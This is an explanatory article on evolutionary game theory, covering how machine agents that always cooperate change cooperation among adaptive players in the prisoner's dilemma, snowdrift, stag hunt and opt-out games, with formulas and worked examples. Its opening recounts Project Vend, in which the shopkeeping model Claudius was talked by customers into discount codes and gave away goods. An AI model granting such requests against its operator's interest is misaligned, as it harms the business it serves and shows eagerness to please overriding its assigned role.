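# When machines that always cooperate help defectors

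## The games, the populations and the machines in the models

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviour spreads or dies out in a population whose members copy one another. Much of it concerns cooperation, which in theory should be rare because helpers give something up. Players who accept help and give none do better, and others copy them. Some models add agents that always cooperate with everyone. These agents originally represented unusually committed people, but researchers now mostly use them to represent machines.

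A shop run by a language model gives a rough idea of such a machine. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had the model Claude run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Customers wrote to the shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, over Slack and talked it into discount codes. It also gave away some goods, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered a 25% employee discount although 99% of its customers were employees, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic guessed that training as a helpful assistant had made the model far too willing to grant requests. In a follow-up that December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), newer models ran the shop much better. But Anthropic compared their business decisions to those of "a friend who just wants to be nice", and the same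 eagerness to please still left Claudius open to exploitation by staff who tried.

Claudius did not always cooperate, since it refused orders for sensitive items. Still, a customer who pressed for a discount could do better than one who paid the asking price. Other customers could have learned to press for discounts too, but they could also have learned generosity from Claudius. Researchers have mostly used models to study whether a machine that cooperates with everyone makes the people around it more or less cooperative. Their answers depend on the game, on who meets whom and on how people copy one another.

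### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. A cooperator bears a cost to benefit the other player. A defector does not, but keeps whatever the other gives. Two cooperators get R each (the reward), and two defectors get P each (the punishment). If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Each player then gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors end up worse off than two cooperators.

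The donation game is the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma, and *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) uses it for its worked cases. A cooperator pays c to give the other player b, with b greater than c, so T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. If b = 3 and c = 1, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, defecting earns 0 and cooperating earns −1, so defecting earns 1 more in both cases.

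The gain from defecting on a cooperator (T − R) equals the gain from defecting on a defector (P − S) in the donation game, but not in general, and much of what follows depends on this. In *Facilitating Cooperation in Human-Agent Hybrid Populations through Autonomous Agents*, Guo, Shen and colleagues (2023) call a positive T − R "greed" and a positive P − S "fear". The prisoner's dilemma has both. The snowdrift game (T > R > S > P) has only greed. Each of two stranded drivers would rather the other did the shovelling, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. The stag hunt (R > T > P > S) has only fear, and each player does best by matching the other's choice. In *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, Masuda (2012) mainly used a borderline prisoner's dilemma in which S and P are both 0, so defecting gains something against cooperators and nothing against defectors.

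Several papers also divide every payoff in the donation game by b − c, so that mutual cooperation is worth 1. This turns payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 into 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5 without changing the game.

### How players change their behaviour

Each player in these models either cooperates or defects, without reasoning about the game. The model repeats a short cycle many thousands of times. Players meet, play and collect their payoffs, and then a player may copy what another does, with a higher chance if the other has earned more. Players usually have no memory of one another and no reputations, so defectors face no reprisals.

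Modellers also choose who meets whom. In a well-mixed population, every player is equally likely to meet every other player. Other models place players on a network where only neighbours meet. Booker and colleagues, for example, used a 50 by 50 square grid on which each player had four neighbours.

Adaptive players can switch strategies, and they represent people. Suppose 25 machines join 100 adaptive players. The machine share, α, is 25 out of 125, or 0.2. (In papers that use y, the number of machines per adaptive player, y = 0.25 and α = y/(1 + y).) If half of the adaptive players cooperate, the cooperating fraction of adaptive players, x, is 0.5. If all the machines cooperate too, 75 of the 125 players cooperate, so the cooperating fraction of everyone, q, is (1 − α)x + α = 0.6.

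Two rules for copying cover most of what follows. Replicator dynamics describes a population so large that luck averages out, and in it payoffs alone drive change among the adaptive players. With machines present, the equation that Guo and colleagues use comes to

dx/dt = (1 − α) · x(1 − x) · (π_C − π_D),

where π_C and π_D are the average payoffs of adaptive cooperators and defectors. The product x(1 − x) is largest when both kinds are equally common and falls to zero when one is missing. In the donation game without machines, π_C − π_D is always −1. A population that starts half cooperative is 27% cooperative after one unit of time, 12% after two and 5% after three, on its way to nothing.

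Pairwise comparison leaves room for error. A player picks another at random and copies that player with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)),

where the payoff difference is the other player's payoff minus the player's own. The number β is the selection strength. In the donation game above, defectors are 1 ahead. With β = 0.1, a cooperator who looks at a defector switches 52.5% of the time, and a defector who looks at a cooperator switches 47.5% of the time, so payoffs barely matter. With β = 5 the figures are 99.3% and 0.7%, and almost nobody copies a player who is doing worse. At β = 0 copying is a coin toss.

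The effect of β depends on the payoffs it multiplies. In the network simulations of Booker and colleagues, players add up their payoffs over all their neighbours. A defector who is 1 ahead in each of four meetings is 4 ahead overall, so β = 1 has the effect that β = 4 would have on averaged payoffs. *Small Bots, Big Impact* (Sharma, Guo and colleagues, 2023) sets β at 10 but uses rescaled payoffs. A payoff difference of 0.1 at β = 10 has the same effect as a difference of 1 at β = 1.

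Masuda used another measure, w, which runs from 0 to 1. With w = 0.1 and T = 2, the best-off possible player is only 11/9 times as likely to be imitated as the worst-off. Masuda also cites a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which subjects failed to imitate the best performer about 30% of the time. Very loosely, picking the better of two options 70% of the time corresponds to a product of β and the payoff difference of about 0.85, well away from both 0.1 and 5.

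In Guo and colleagues' models, adaptive players can copy machines under pairwise comparison but not under replicator dynamics. In the earlier example with 25 cooperating machines, if all 100 adaptive players defect, they defect forever under replicator dynamics, because x is 0 and there is no adaptive cooperator to copy. Under pairwise comparison, a defector picks another player at random, and about one time in five that player is a machine. The defector then copies the machine nearly half the time if β is 0.1, and less than once in a hundred times if β is 5. The role-model effect is the rise in cooperation that comes from copying the machines, whatever they earn.

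Modellers assume, rather than measure, whether people would copy a machine. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) lets a human player choose either a human or an AI agent as a role model. Booker and colleagues allow the selection strength for copying humans to differ from that for copying machines. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, let adaptive players copy only each other in their main model, and add what they call an imitation channel in an extension. Pairwise comparison can also govern the choice of machine, as in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), where users compare how satisfied they are and copy one another's AI assistants.

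### The machines

Three kinds of programmed agent recur in the models. An unconditional machine cooperator cooperates with everyone, and an always-defecting machine defects against everyone. A discriminating machine cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. In a single meeting, it can do this only if it knows what the other player is about to do. Booker and colleagues, who call the three Samaritan, Malicious and Discriminatory AI, assume in their main analysis that it always knows. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, an adaptive player receives the following payoffs from a meeting with each machine.

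| Machine | A cooperator gets | A defector gets | Defecting is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with everyone | 2 | 3 | 1 more |
| Always defects | −1 | 0 | 1 more |
| Cooperates only with cooperators | 2 | 0 | 2 less |

The 3 in the top row is the subsidy, the payoff defectors get from machines that cooperate with them. Only the discriminating machine makes defecting a losing choice. But Booker and colleagues give this machine no role-model effect, because it mirrors whoever it meets and so defectors only see it defect. In other models, Guo and colleagues' machines cooperate with a fixed probability, and some of Sharma and colleagues' machines decline to play in return for a small guaranteed payoff.

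The agent that never changes came from models of opinion, where there are no payoffs. In the voter model, people picked at random repeatedly take on the opinion of a random neighbour. In 2003 Mobilia, in *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, added one "zealot" who favoured one of the two opinions but could still pick up the other from neighbours. On a line or a flat grid, this zealot eventually won everyone over. In three dimensions its influence faded with distance. The zealots in Mobilia, Petersen and Redner's *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (2007) never changed at all. A handful on each side was enough to prevent consensus, however many ordinary voters there were. Where everyone can meet everyone, the average opinion in their equations settles at the zealots' average, so if all the zealots hold the same opinion, everyone ends up with it.

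The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) lists "inflexibles" as a name for zealots in models of majority rule, and *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (2011) calls groups of them "committed minorities". Masuda extended the use of zealots from opinion models to social dilemmas, but warned that opinions and games are fundamentally different. A defector who copies a zealous cooperator takes on the cost c, whereas a voter loses nothing by adopting a zealot's opinion.

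Researchers then made the fixed agent a machine. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, added "bots" to some of the networks in which 1,024 people played a cooperation game. Sharma and colleagues based their bots explicitly on committed individuals, and Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, studied bots that almost always cooperate. Fu and colleagues use language models in this role and call them "insistent" agents. The label "Samaritan AI" is still in use, but it does not always mean the same thing. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, the Samaritans play a bargaining game, and those who receive offers hold out for a high one, so they are not unconditionally generous.

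### What "undermines cooperation" can mean

The claim that machine cooperators undermine cooperation may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The weakest sense in which machines help defectors is that defectors earn more, which is nearly always true. In the donation game with half the adaptive players cooperating, defectors average 1.5 without machines and 1.8 when the machine share is 0.2. But cooperators meet the same machines, and their average rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

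How the machines change the defectors' advantage, their average payoff minus that of cooperators, depends on the game. In the donation game, the advantage stays at 1. In Masuda's version of the prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5, it rises from 0.25 to 0.30, because there defecting earns more than cooperating only against cooperators, and the machines add cooperators. In a stag hunt, it falls.

Most people probably take the claim to mean that fewer adaptive players cooperate. Payoffs alone do not determine whether this happens. In the donation game with x = 0.5, a machine share of 0.2 and players using pairwise comparison, cooperation among the adaptive players rises at β = 0.1 and falls at β = 5, although every payoff is the same. It also matters to count only the adaptive players, as Si and colleagues do. If x falls from 0.5 to 0.4 when the machines arrive, q still rises from 0.5 to 0.52 because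 it includes the machines.

None of the three claims by itself shows that people are worse off. In the last case, defectors earn more and fewer people cooperate, yet the average adaptive player's payoff rises from 1 to 1.16. With these numbers, the average stays above 1 as long as more than about 29% of adaptive players keep cooperating, and drops to 0.6 if they all stop. These averages leave out the machines' own costs, which somebody has to cover. Cooperation can also rise while payoffs fall. *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (2024) reports that on networks, bots that penalize the players around them promote cooperation more effectively than bots that give them a benefit.

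## How machine cooperators change payoffs when everyone can meet everyone

A machine that always cooperates can influence people by changing their payoffs and by being copied. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone, and people copy only one another, the machines act only through payoffs. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in existing models a small fraction of unconditional cooperators is enough to stabilise cooperation, but under these conditions that holds in the stag hunt and not in the prisoner's dilemma or the snowdrift game. In the prisoner's dilemma the machines don't change where the population ends up, and in the snowdrift game they lead people to cooperate less.

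### The formula for the defectors' advantage

In a well-mixed population, a player's next partner cooperates with probability q, the cooperating fraction of everyone, machines included. A defector gets T from a partner who cooperates and P from one who defects, so defectors average

π_D = qT + (1 − q)P.

Cooperators meet the same mix of partners, get R or S from them, and average

π_C = qR + (1 − q)S.

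Subtracting the second line from the first gives the defectors' advantage:

π_D − π_C = q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S).

The payoff advantage of defecting is a weighted average of greed (T − R) and fear (P − S), with weight q on greed. Machines that always cooperate affect it only through q, which equals (1 − α)x + α. However few people cooperate, q is at least α.

A defector who meets a machine gets T, and a cooperator who meets one gets R. Only the difference between these payoffs affects who copies whom, so the subsidy does not appear in the formula. A benefit that machines give to defectors does not favour defection if cooperators receive the same benefit.

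In the donation game, greed and fear both equal c, so the advantage of defection is qc + (1 − q)c = c for any q. A machine share of α raises the average payoff of cooperators and defectors alike by αb(1 − x). The increase is largest when few people cooperate, because a machine then replaces a partner who would probably have defected. Sharma (2024), in *Strategic Dynamics of Cooperation*, notes that committed cooperators may leave the advantage of defection unchanged while making meetings between cooperators more common.

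In some other prisoner's dilemmas, machines increase the defectors' advantage. Guo and colleagues use T = 1.3, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2, so greed is 0.3 and fear is 0.2. Suppose again that no adaptive player cooperates. Without machines, defectors earn nothing and a lone cooperator would earn −0.2. With one machine per person (α = 0.5), a defector meets a machine half the time and earns 0.65 on average, while a lone cooperator would earn 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. Machines therefore raise the defector's payoff by 0.65 and the cooperator's by 0.6, so the defector's advantage grows by only 0.05, from 0.20 to 0.25.

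Machines raise defectors' advantage here because greed exceeds fear, and they lower it when fear exceeds greed. With T = 1.1 and S = −0.5, greed is 0.1 and fear is 0.5, and the same number of machines cuts the advantage from 0.5 to 0.3. Defectors still gain 0.55 each on average from the machines, but cooperators gain more because they meet machines in place of some defectors.

Machines cannot change who is ahead in either case. The defectors' advantage is a weighted average of T − R and P − S, so in any prisoner's dilemma with T > R and P > S, defectors earn more than cooperators at every machine share. The most that machines can do is move the advantage from P − S, its value when nobody cooperates, towards T − R, its value when everyone does. In the borderline game that Masuda uses, fear is zero (P = S), so when no adaptive player cooperates, defectors are ahead only if there are machines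 to exploit.

### Why the machines change the speed and not the end

In the replicator equation, the sign of the payoff difference π_C − π_D decides whether x, the cooperating fraction of adaptive players, rises or falls. In a prisoner's dilemma the difference is always negative, so x falls towards zero from any starting point short of full cooperation. Guo and colleagues state as a theorem that adding machines to a prisoner's dilemma changes how fast people turn to defection, but not the final outcome. The theorem covers machines that always cooperate, machines that always defect, and machines that cooperate with any fixed probability in between. Conversely, in the harmony game, where cooperating is always the better choice, everyone ends up cooperating whatever the machines do.

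Machines affect the speed by changing the defectors' advantage, as above, and by introducing the factor 1 − α into the equation. One way to read this factor is that a player looks at someone chosen at random from the whole population. With probability α that is a machine, and nothing happens because people in this model do not copy machines. In the donation game, the defectors' advantage stays at c, so this factor is the only effect. With as many machines as people, the slide takes twice as long.

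With Guo and colleagues' payoffs, the two effects oppose each other. When hardly anyone cooperates, a machine share of α = 0.5 raises defectors' advantage from 0.20 to 0.25, but the factor 1 − α halves it to 0.125, so cooperation declines more slowly than it would without machines. If greed is more than twice fear, the first few machines instead speed up the decline in a population where few people cooperate. With greed at 0.5 and fear at 0.1, for example, a machine share of 0.2 makes the last cooperators disappear about 44% faster.

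The slowing may not be robust, because it depends on people wasting some of their comparisons on machines. If people ignored machines and compared themselves only with one another, the slowing factor would vanish. The result about where the slide ends is more robust, since it needs only that defectors earn more and that people copy whoever earns more. Guo and colleagues also tested this result with pairwise comparison, where people can copy machines. At a selection strength of 100, cooperation still hardly appeared in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever the machines did. At a selection strength of 1, cooperating machines raised cooperation because of the role-model effect.

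So when only payoffs matter, people in the prisoner's dilemma all end up defecting, with or without always-cooperating machines. With the machines, each person earns αT instead of nothing.

### What happens when people can leave

The subsidy does more harm when players have a third option that competes with defecting and that the machines do not reward. Sharma and colleagues study a prisoner's dilemma in which players can also opt out. If either player opts out, both get a small guaranteed payoff, s. The other payoffs are those of the donation game divided by b − c, so R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + r and S = −r, where r = c/(b − c).

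Without machines, people can escape mutual defection by opting out. Defectors displace cooperators, but then they meet only each other and earn nothing. Opting out earns s, so it spreads until nobody plays. At that point, nobody gains from cooperation or gets exploited.

Machines that always cooperate give defectors a reason to come back. If every adaptive player defects, each earns T from the machines and nothing from the others, which averages αT. Someone who leaves earns s. Leaving beats defecting only while αT is less than s, so once the machine share passes

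α = s/T,

it no longer does. With T = 1.2 and s = 0.3, that happens at α = 0.25, or one machine for every three people.

Defection also returns at smaller machine shares, but only partly. If all the adaptive players have left and one goes back to defecting, that player gets T from the machines and s from everybody else, which is better than s from everybody. More players follow until defectors meet one another so often that their average payoff falls back to s. With the same payoffs, a third of the adaptive players defect at α = 0.1, three quarters at α = 0.2 and all of them at α = 0.25. Cooperators do not return, because a defector earns r more than a cooperator would when the partner plays, and the same when the partner has left.

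Sharma and colleagues' numerical results for well-mixed populations fit this calculation when imitation is strong. They set r at 0.2 and added 0.2, 0.6 or 1 bots per player, which are machine shares of 0.17, 0.38 and 0.5. By the formula, defecting beats leaving at those shares if s is below 0.2, 0.45 and 0.6 respectively, and Sharma and colleagues describe their s as small. They found that everyone left when there were no bots, but that defectors took over the population when there were cooperative bots and imitation was strong. They explain that meeting more cooperators makes opting out less attractive and lets free-riders benefit.

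The calculation also explains why neither bots that always defect nor bots that always opt out helped cooperation in the study's well-mixed population. Anyone who returns to the game gets nothing from a defecting bot, and a defector gets the same s from a bot that opts out as from leaving, so neither bot gives people a reason to stop leaving.

When imitation is weak, the outcome reverses and cooperators take over. A calculation based on payoffs alone cannot give this outcome, because it leaves out people copying the bots.

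### Crowding out in the snowdrift game

In the snowdrift game S is larger than P, so fear is negative: against a defector, it pays to cooperate. The formula for the defectors' advantage becomes

π_D − π_C = q(T − R) − (1 − q)(S − P).

When most players cooperate, defectors are ahead. When few do, cooperators are ahead. The population therefore settles at the value of q where the two earn the same,

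q* = (S − P) / ((T − R) + (S − P)).

Guo and colleagues set T = 1.2, R = 1, S = 0.5 and P = 0, which gives an equilibrium share of cooperators of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.714. If the share rises above that, defectors earn more than cooperators, and people copy them until it falls back. The reverse happens if it drops below.

Now add machines that always cooperate. The balance depends on how many of a player's partners cooperate, and it makes no difference whether those partners are people or machines. So q goes back to 0.714, and people make up only what the machines leave over:

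x = (0.714 − α) / (1 − α).

Among 100 people with no machines, about 71 cooperate. With 50 machines added (α = 1/3), the balance requires 107 cooperators out of 150 players. The machines supply 50 of them, so only 57 people cooperate, 14 fewer than before. With 250 machines for the same 100 people, α reaches 0.714 and none of the people cooperate.

Economists call this kind of effect crowding out, as when public spending on a good leads private donors to give less. Total cooperation stays at 71% of the population because machines replace the people who stop cooperating. People's incomes also stay level. At the balance point, a cooperator earns 0.714 × 1 + 0.286 × 0.5 and a defector earns 0.714 × 1.2, and both come to 0.857. People's incomes start to rise only when the machine share passes 0.714, because no human cooperators are left to drop out and each further machine adds to what defectors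 collect.

Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, found the same decline in simulations of finite well-mixed populations. They replaced up to half of the players with committed cooperators (zealots) and measured cooperation only among the rest. In the hawk-dove (snowdrift) game, defectors exploited the zealots, and cooperation among ordinary players fell as zealots became more numerous. This trend agreed with their equations for an infinite population. Masuda had earlier found the opposite, that zealots spread cooperation in the snowdrift game. *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots* (2013) repeats that cooperation wins if zealots are numerous or selection is weak. In these models, however, players copy the zealots as well as earning payoffs from them.

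### Why defecting machines have the opposite effect

A machine that always defects lowers q. In the snowdrift game a lower q makes cooperating the better choice, so more people cooperate until q is back at 0.714. With a share α of such machines, the adaptive players alone have to supply all the cooperation, and

x = 0.714 / (1 − α).

The share of people who cooperate reaches 1 at α = 0.286. Forty defecting machines are enough to make all 100 people cooperate, and Guo and colleagues prove that no other kind of machine does it with fewer. The number of machines needed per person is (T − R)/(S − P), which here is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

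At α = 0.286 the adaptive players all cooperate, but they earn 0.857 on average, the same as before the machines arrived. Adding more defecting machines beyond that point lowers their incomes, because no defectors remain among them who could switch to cooperating and make up for it. The table gives the adaptive players' cooperation and average payoff for both kinds of machine, using Guo and colleagues' payoffs.

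| Machine share (α) | Cooperating, with machines that always cooperate | Average payoff | Cooperating, with machines that always defect | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 0.86 | 71% | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 64% | 0.86 | 89% | 0.86 |
| 0.33 | 57% | 0.86 | 100% | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 0.86 | 100% | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0.96 | 100% | 0.60 |

Machines that always defect look better than machines that always cooperate if the measure is how much people cooperate, but at a machine share of 0.8 people would earn over a third less with the defecting machines.

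Most real machines would be somewhere between the two kinds. Guo and colleagues let theirs cooperate with a fixed probability φ, and with y machines per person the balance point is

x = q* + y(q* − φ).

If φ equals q*, the machines behave like the average player and x does not change. If φ is higher, people cooperate less, and if it is lower, they cooperate more. Machines can therefore raise cooperation among people without defecting most of the time. Guo and colleagues count any machine with φ of at least 0.5 as cooperative, yet machines that cooperate 60% of the time raise x from 0.71 to 0.83 when there is one machine per person. With four machines per person the effect is larger: everyone cooperates if φ is below about 0.64, and nobody does if it is above about 0.89.

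Crowding out also happens in larger groups. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024), in *The art of compensation*, modelled a collective-risk game in which each member of a group of six can pay a tenth of their money towards a common goal. If fewer than three pay, there is some probability (the risk) that all six lose everything they have left. Some members are machines that pay with a fixed probability, and people copy only other people. In groups of three people and three machines facing a high risk, people paid when the machines seldom did, and largely stopped when the machines were very likely to pay. As on the snowbound road, contributing is worthwhile only if the others would fall short without it. With four machines and two people, the people never paid. The machines in a group either all pay or all don't, so two people could not change whether the group reached its goal.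 Adding machines raised the success rate when the risk was low. When the risk was high, adding them to groups that could have reached the goal alone never raised the success rate and sometimes lowered it. Terrucha and colleagues note a similar pattern in an experiment with real people, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, where mixed groups were no more successful than all-human ones, but the people in them ended up with more money on average.

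### Why cooperating machines help in the stag hunt

In the stag hunt greed is negative, because mutual cooperation pays more than defecting on a cooperator. Guo and colleagues use T = 0.6, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2, and the defectors' advantage is then

0.2(1 − q) − 0.4q,

which is zero at q = 1/3. The balance point is unstable this time. Above it cooperators earn more, so people copy them and q rises further. Below it defectors earn more and q falls. Without machines, a population that starts less than one-third cooperative ends with everyone defecting, and one that starts above that ends with everyone cooperating.

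Machines that always cooperate keep q from falling below α, their share of the population. When α is one-third, or 50 machines for 100 people, the population starts above the balance point as long as at least one person cooperates. Cooperators then earn more from the start, and everyone ends up cooperating. Smaller shares of machines also help. At α = 0.2, only 17% of people need to cooperate at the start, instead of the 33% needed without machines.

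Defectors gain from the machines here too, getting a payoff of 0.6 at every meeting. But cooperators get 1, so people do better against machines by cooperating than by defecting, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game.

In the stag hunt, machines that always defect keep q from rising above 1 − α. Once they make up two-thirds of the population, q cannot exceed one-third, and cooperation collapses whatever its starting level. Guo and colleagues stress that a large majority of the wrong machines can wipe out cooperation in both their stag hunt and their snowdrift game, although a minority of the right ones brings everyone to cooperate.

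In Cardillo and Masuda's stag hunt simulations, cooperation jumped suddenly at a threshold of about 15% committed cooperators. Below it, almost nobody else cooperated, and above it everybody did. That threshold is lower than one-third, but no single threshold applies to every game, because the balance point, (P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S)), depends on the payoffs. When a player loses little by cooperating alone, few machines are enough. Cardillo and Masuda found no such jump in the prisoner's dilemma or the hawk-dove game, where committed cooperators could not start the feedback that makes cooperation spread by itself.

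### Who pays for the subsidy

The payoffs above don't account for who funds the machines. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, take 25 machines and 100 people who all defect, with each player making one move per round. The machines pay 1 each and hand out 75 in total. Four out of five partners are people, so people receive 60 and machines receive 15. If the machines' owner keeps what they earn, the owner pays 25 − 15 = 10 a round, or 0.4 per machine. The owner keeps paying this for as long as the machines run, because nobody starts cooperating in return. If machines made up c/b of the population, here one-third, they would meet one another often enough to break even, but each defector would still earn 1 more per round than they would without machines.

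People gain 60 and the owner loses 10. Even if the owner recovered the whole loss from them through prices or taxes, they would still be 50 better off than without the machines. So if people would have defected anyway, the machines' effect on total payoffs is not a reason to oppose them in a plain donation game.

Machines that always cooperate may bring people no gain once people adjust their strategies. In the game where players can opt out, everyone does so when there are no machines, and earns s. If machines make up less than s/T of the population, people still earn s on average, because they switch to defecting until defectors' income falls to s. With T = 1.2, s = 0.3 and a machine share of α = 0.2, three quarters of people exploit the machines but are no richer for it. Each machine earns about 0.14, less than half of what it would get by opting out. When α is above s/T, people do gain,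 because they earn αT, which is more than s.

The snowdrift game wastes the machines' work in a similar way. In the version that *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* uses, getting home is worth b to each of two stranded drivers, and clearing the road costs c, which they split if both shovel. If b = 3 and c = 2, then T = 3, R = 2, S = 1 and P = 0, and the population settles with half of all players shovelling. In a quarter of meetings neither driver shovels, and both stay stuck.

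If one player in four is a machine that always shovels, the share of people who shovel falls to one-third, and half of all players still shovel. Each person saves an average of 0.25 per meeting by shovelling less often, but loses the same amount because the chance that they and their partner both stay in their cars and get stuck rises from a quarter to a third. People still earn 1.5 per meeting, so the machines don't make them better off. A machine has no home to get to, so its owner loses 1.5 per meeting, the average cost of shovelling when half of its partners help.

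The stag hunt is the only game here in which the burden on the machines' owner can end. With Guo and colleagues' payoffs and a machine share of 0.4, a machine among defectors earns 0.28 on average, slightly more than the defectors' 0.24. As people switch to cooperating, its average payoff and everyone else's rise to 1. The owner could then remove the machines, because with everyone cooperating, q is far above one-third and nobody would have a reason to go back to defecting.

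## When imitating the machines outweighs the payments to defectors

If people copy both machines and one another, every machine that always cooperates is a permanent example of cooperation. Human cooperators earn less than defectors and eventually switch, but these machines keep cooperating however little they earn.

In the prisoner's dilemma, payoffs alone lead everyone to defect, so copying the machines can only raise the final level of cooperation, though the size of the increase still has to be worked out. In the snowdrift game, where some people cooperate even without the machines, the same machines can raise or lower cooperation.

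### Masuda's condition for full cooperation

Masuda had people in mind, such as soldiers, members of sports teams and perhaps charity campaigners. He wanted to explain why cooperation seems to spread through social networks like a contagion even though defecting earns a higher payoff. The model is a very large well-mixed population with y zealots for every ordinary player. Everyone plays everyone, with R = 1, S = P = 0 and T above 1. Then the following cycle repeats.

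1. Each player gets a fitness of 1 − w + w × (average payoff). At w = 0 everyone's fitness is 1, and at w = 1 fitness equals payoff.
2. The model picks one player at random. A zealot keeps cooperating.
3. An ordinary player draws an example from the whole population, zealots included, and copies what that player does. The chance of drawing someone is proportional to that player's fitness.

Theorists call this the Moran process. Its outcome depends on two flows. Defectors turn into cooperators at a rate proportional to (1 − x)(x + y) × the cooperators' fitness, because x + y cooperators are available to copy for every ordinary player. Cooperators turn into defectors at a rate proportional to x(1 − x) × the defectors' fitness. Cooperation therefore grows as long as

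(x + y) / x > defectors' fitness / cooperators' fitness.

The left side is the number of cooperative examples per person who cooperates. It is huge when hardly anyone cooperates, so cooperation never dies out. As x approaches 1, it falls to 1 + y. At that point cooperators have a fitness of 1 and a lone defector has 1 + w(T − 1), so cooperation goes all the way if y is at least w(T − 1), or

T ≤ 1 + y/w.

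Masuda shows that the equation has at most one balance point short of full cooperation, so this condition settles the matter.

With one zealot for every 20 people (y = 0.05) and w = 0.1, everyone ends up cooperating for any T up to 1.5, even when a defector among cooperators earns 50% more than they do. At w = 1, the limit on T drops to 1.05.

Above the limit, cooperation settles at a partial level. With T = 1.5 and w = 1, defectors are 1.5 times as fit as cooperators, so cooperation is stable when there are 1.5 cooperative examples, counting both humans and zealots, for each human cooperator. With one zealot for every twenty people, this happens when two of the twenty cooperate, or 10%. With T = 2.5 and w = 0.1, about 55% cooperate. Without zealots, nobody would cooperate in either case. The zealots sustain this cooperation even though they increase the defectors' advantage in this version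 of the game.

The outcome hardly changed when Masuda had the zealots commit to cooperating in only 90% of their updates and follow the ordinary rule in the rest. The number of zealots mattered much more. The initial level of cooperation made no difference, so cooperation can spread even when only the zealots cooperate at first.

### Why the snowdrift result reverses

In the snowdrift game, Masuda used T = 1.5, R = 1, S = 0.5 and P = 0. With these payoffs, half of the players cooperate when there are no zealots. With zealots, far more than half of the ordinary players cooperated over a wide range of settings, especially at w = 0.1. If people had cooperated less because machines already did, an effect called crowding out, the share would have fallen below half.

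The difference arises when cooperators and defectors earn the same. If people copy only other people, equal earnings give nobody a reason to switch, and the mix stays the same. If they also copy zealots, the zealots add examples of cooperation but not of defection, so more people switch to cooperation than to defection. This continues until defectors earn enough more than cooperators to stop it.

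With 20 machines per 100 people and these payoffs, crowding out alone would leave 40 people cooperating instead of 50. In Masuda's equations, 70 cooperate at w = 1 and all 100 do at w = 0.1.

But w = 1 is not very strong selection. It means that a player who earns twice as much is twice as likely to serve as an example, and lower earners still get copied often. Pairwise comparison allows much stronger selection, and there the balance condition becomes

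(x + y) / x = exp(β × defectors' advantage).

With 20 machines per 100 people, this gives 44 cooperators at β = 10, fewer than with no machines, and the number falls towards 40 as β grows further. The two effects cancel at a β of about 4. The machines raise cooperation among people when β is below that value and lower it when β is above. The break-even value hardly depends on the number of machines, rising from 4.0 for a handful to 4.4 for one machine per person. It does depend on the payoffs, since β multiplies them.

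### How long cooperation takes to win in a finite population

Partial cooperation can last forever in an infinite population but not in a finite one, as Nakajima and Masuda point out in *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots*. Even if everyone else defects, somebody will sooner or later copy a zealous cooperator. Once everyone cooperates, there is no defector left to copy, so cooperation is permanent. A single zealous cooperator is therefore enough to guarantee that chance eventually leads to full cooperation, in the prisoner's dilemma and every other game they consider.

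In the prisoner's dilemma above, that time depends on whether T is below the limit 1 + y/w. If it is, the number of individual updates needed grows like N ln N, where N is the number of ordinary players, so each person has to update about twice as many times in a population of 10,000 as in one of 100. If T is above the limit, the time grows exponentially with N, and large populations stay at partial cooperation for any period that matters. The limit from the infinite model therefore still separates success from failure. With T = 1.2 and one zealot per ten people, for example, a large population reaches full cooperation in a reasonable time only if w is below 0.5.

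Nakajima and Masuda also prove that every game has a selection strength below which the zealots win quickly. Without zealots, a slow game stays slow when selection weakens, because weaker selection doesn't change which strategy has the higher payoff.

Their coordination game shows how much copying adds when the machines already help through payoffs. Two players get 1 each if they make the same choice and nothing if they don't. If machines act only through payoffs, there must be one for every person before a lone cooperator does better than the defectors. If people also copy the machines, about 21 per 100 people are enough for cooperation to take over quickly, even at w = 1. With slightly fewer, the population gets stuck at a low level of cooperation. In a run with 200 people and 40 machines, the population tended to stick at around 10% cooperation, and beyond about 20% the rest followed easily.

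In the donation game, a larger benefit b helps cooperation under the Moran process, which depends on the ratio of the two fitnesses. If b = 3 and c = 1, a defector among cooperators earns 3 against their 2, which is 50% more. If b = 10, the defector earns 10 against 9, which is only 11% more. Nakajima and Masuda's condition for cooperation to win quickly at any selection strength is therefore one zealot for every two people when b = 3, and one for every nine when b = 10. A large b loses this advantage under pairwise comparison, which depends on the difference between payoffs, because that difference is c whatever b is.

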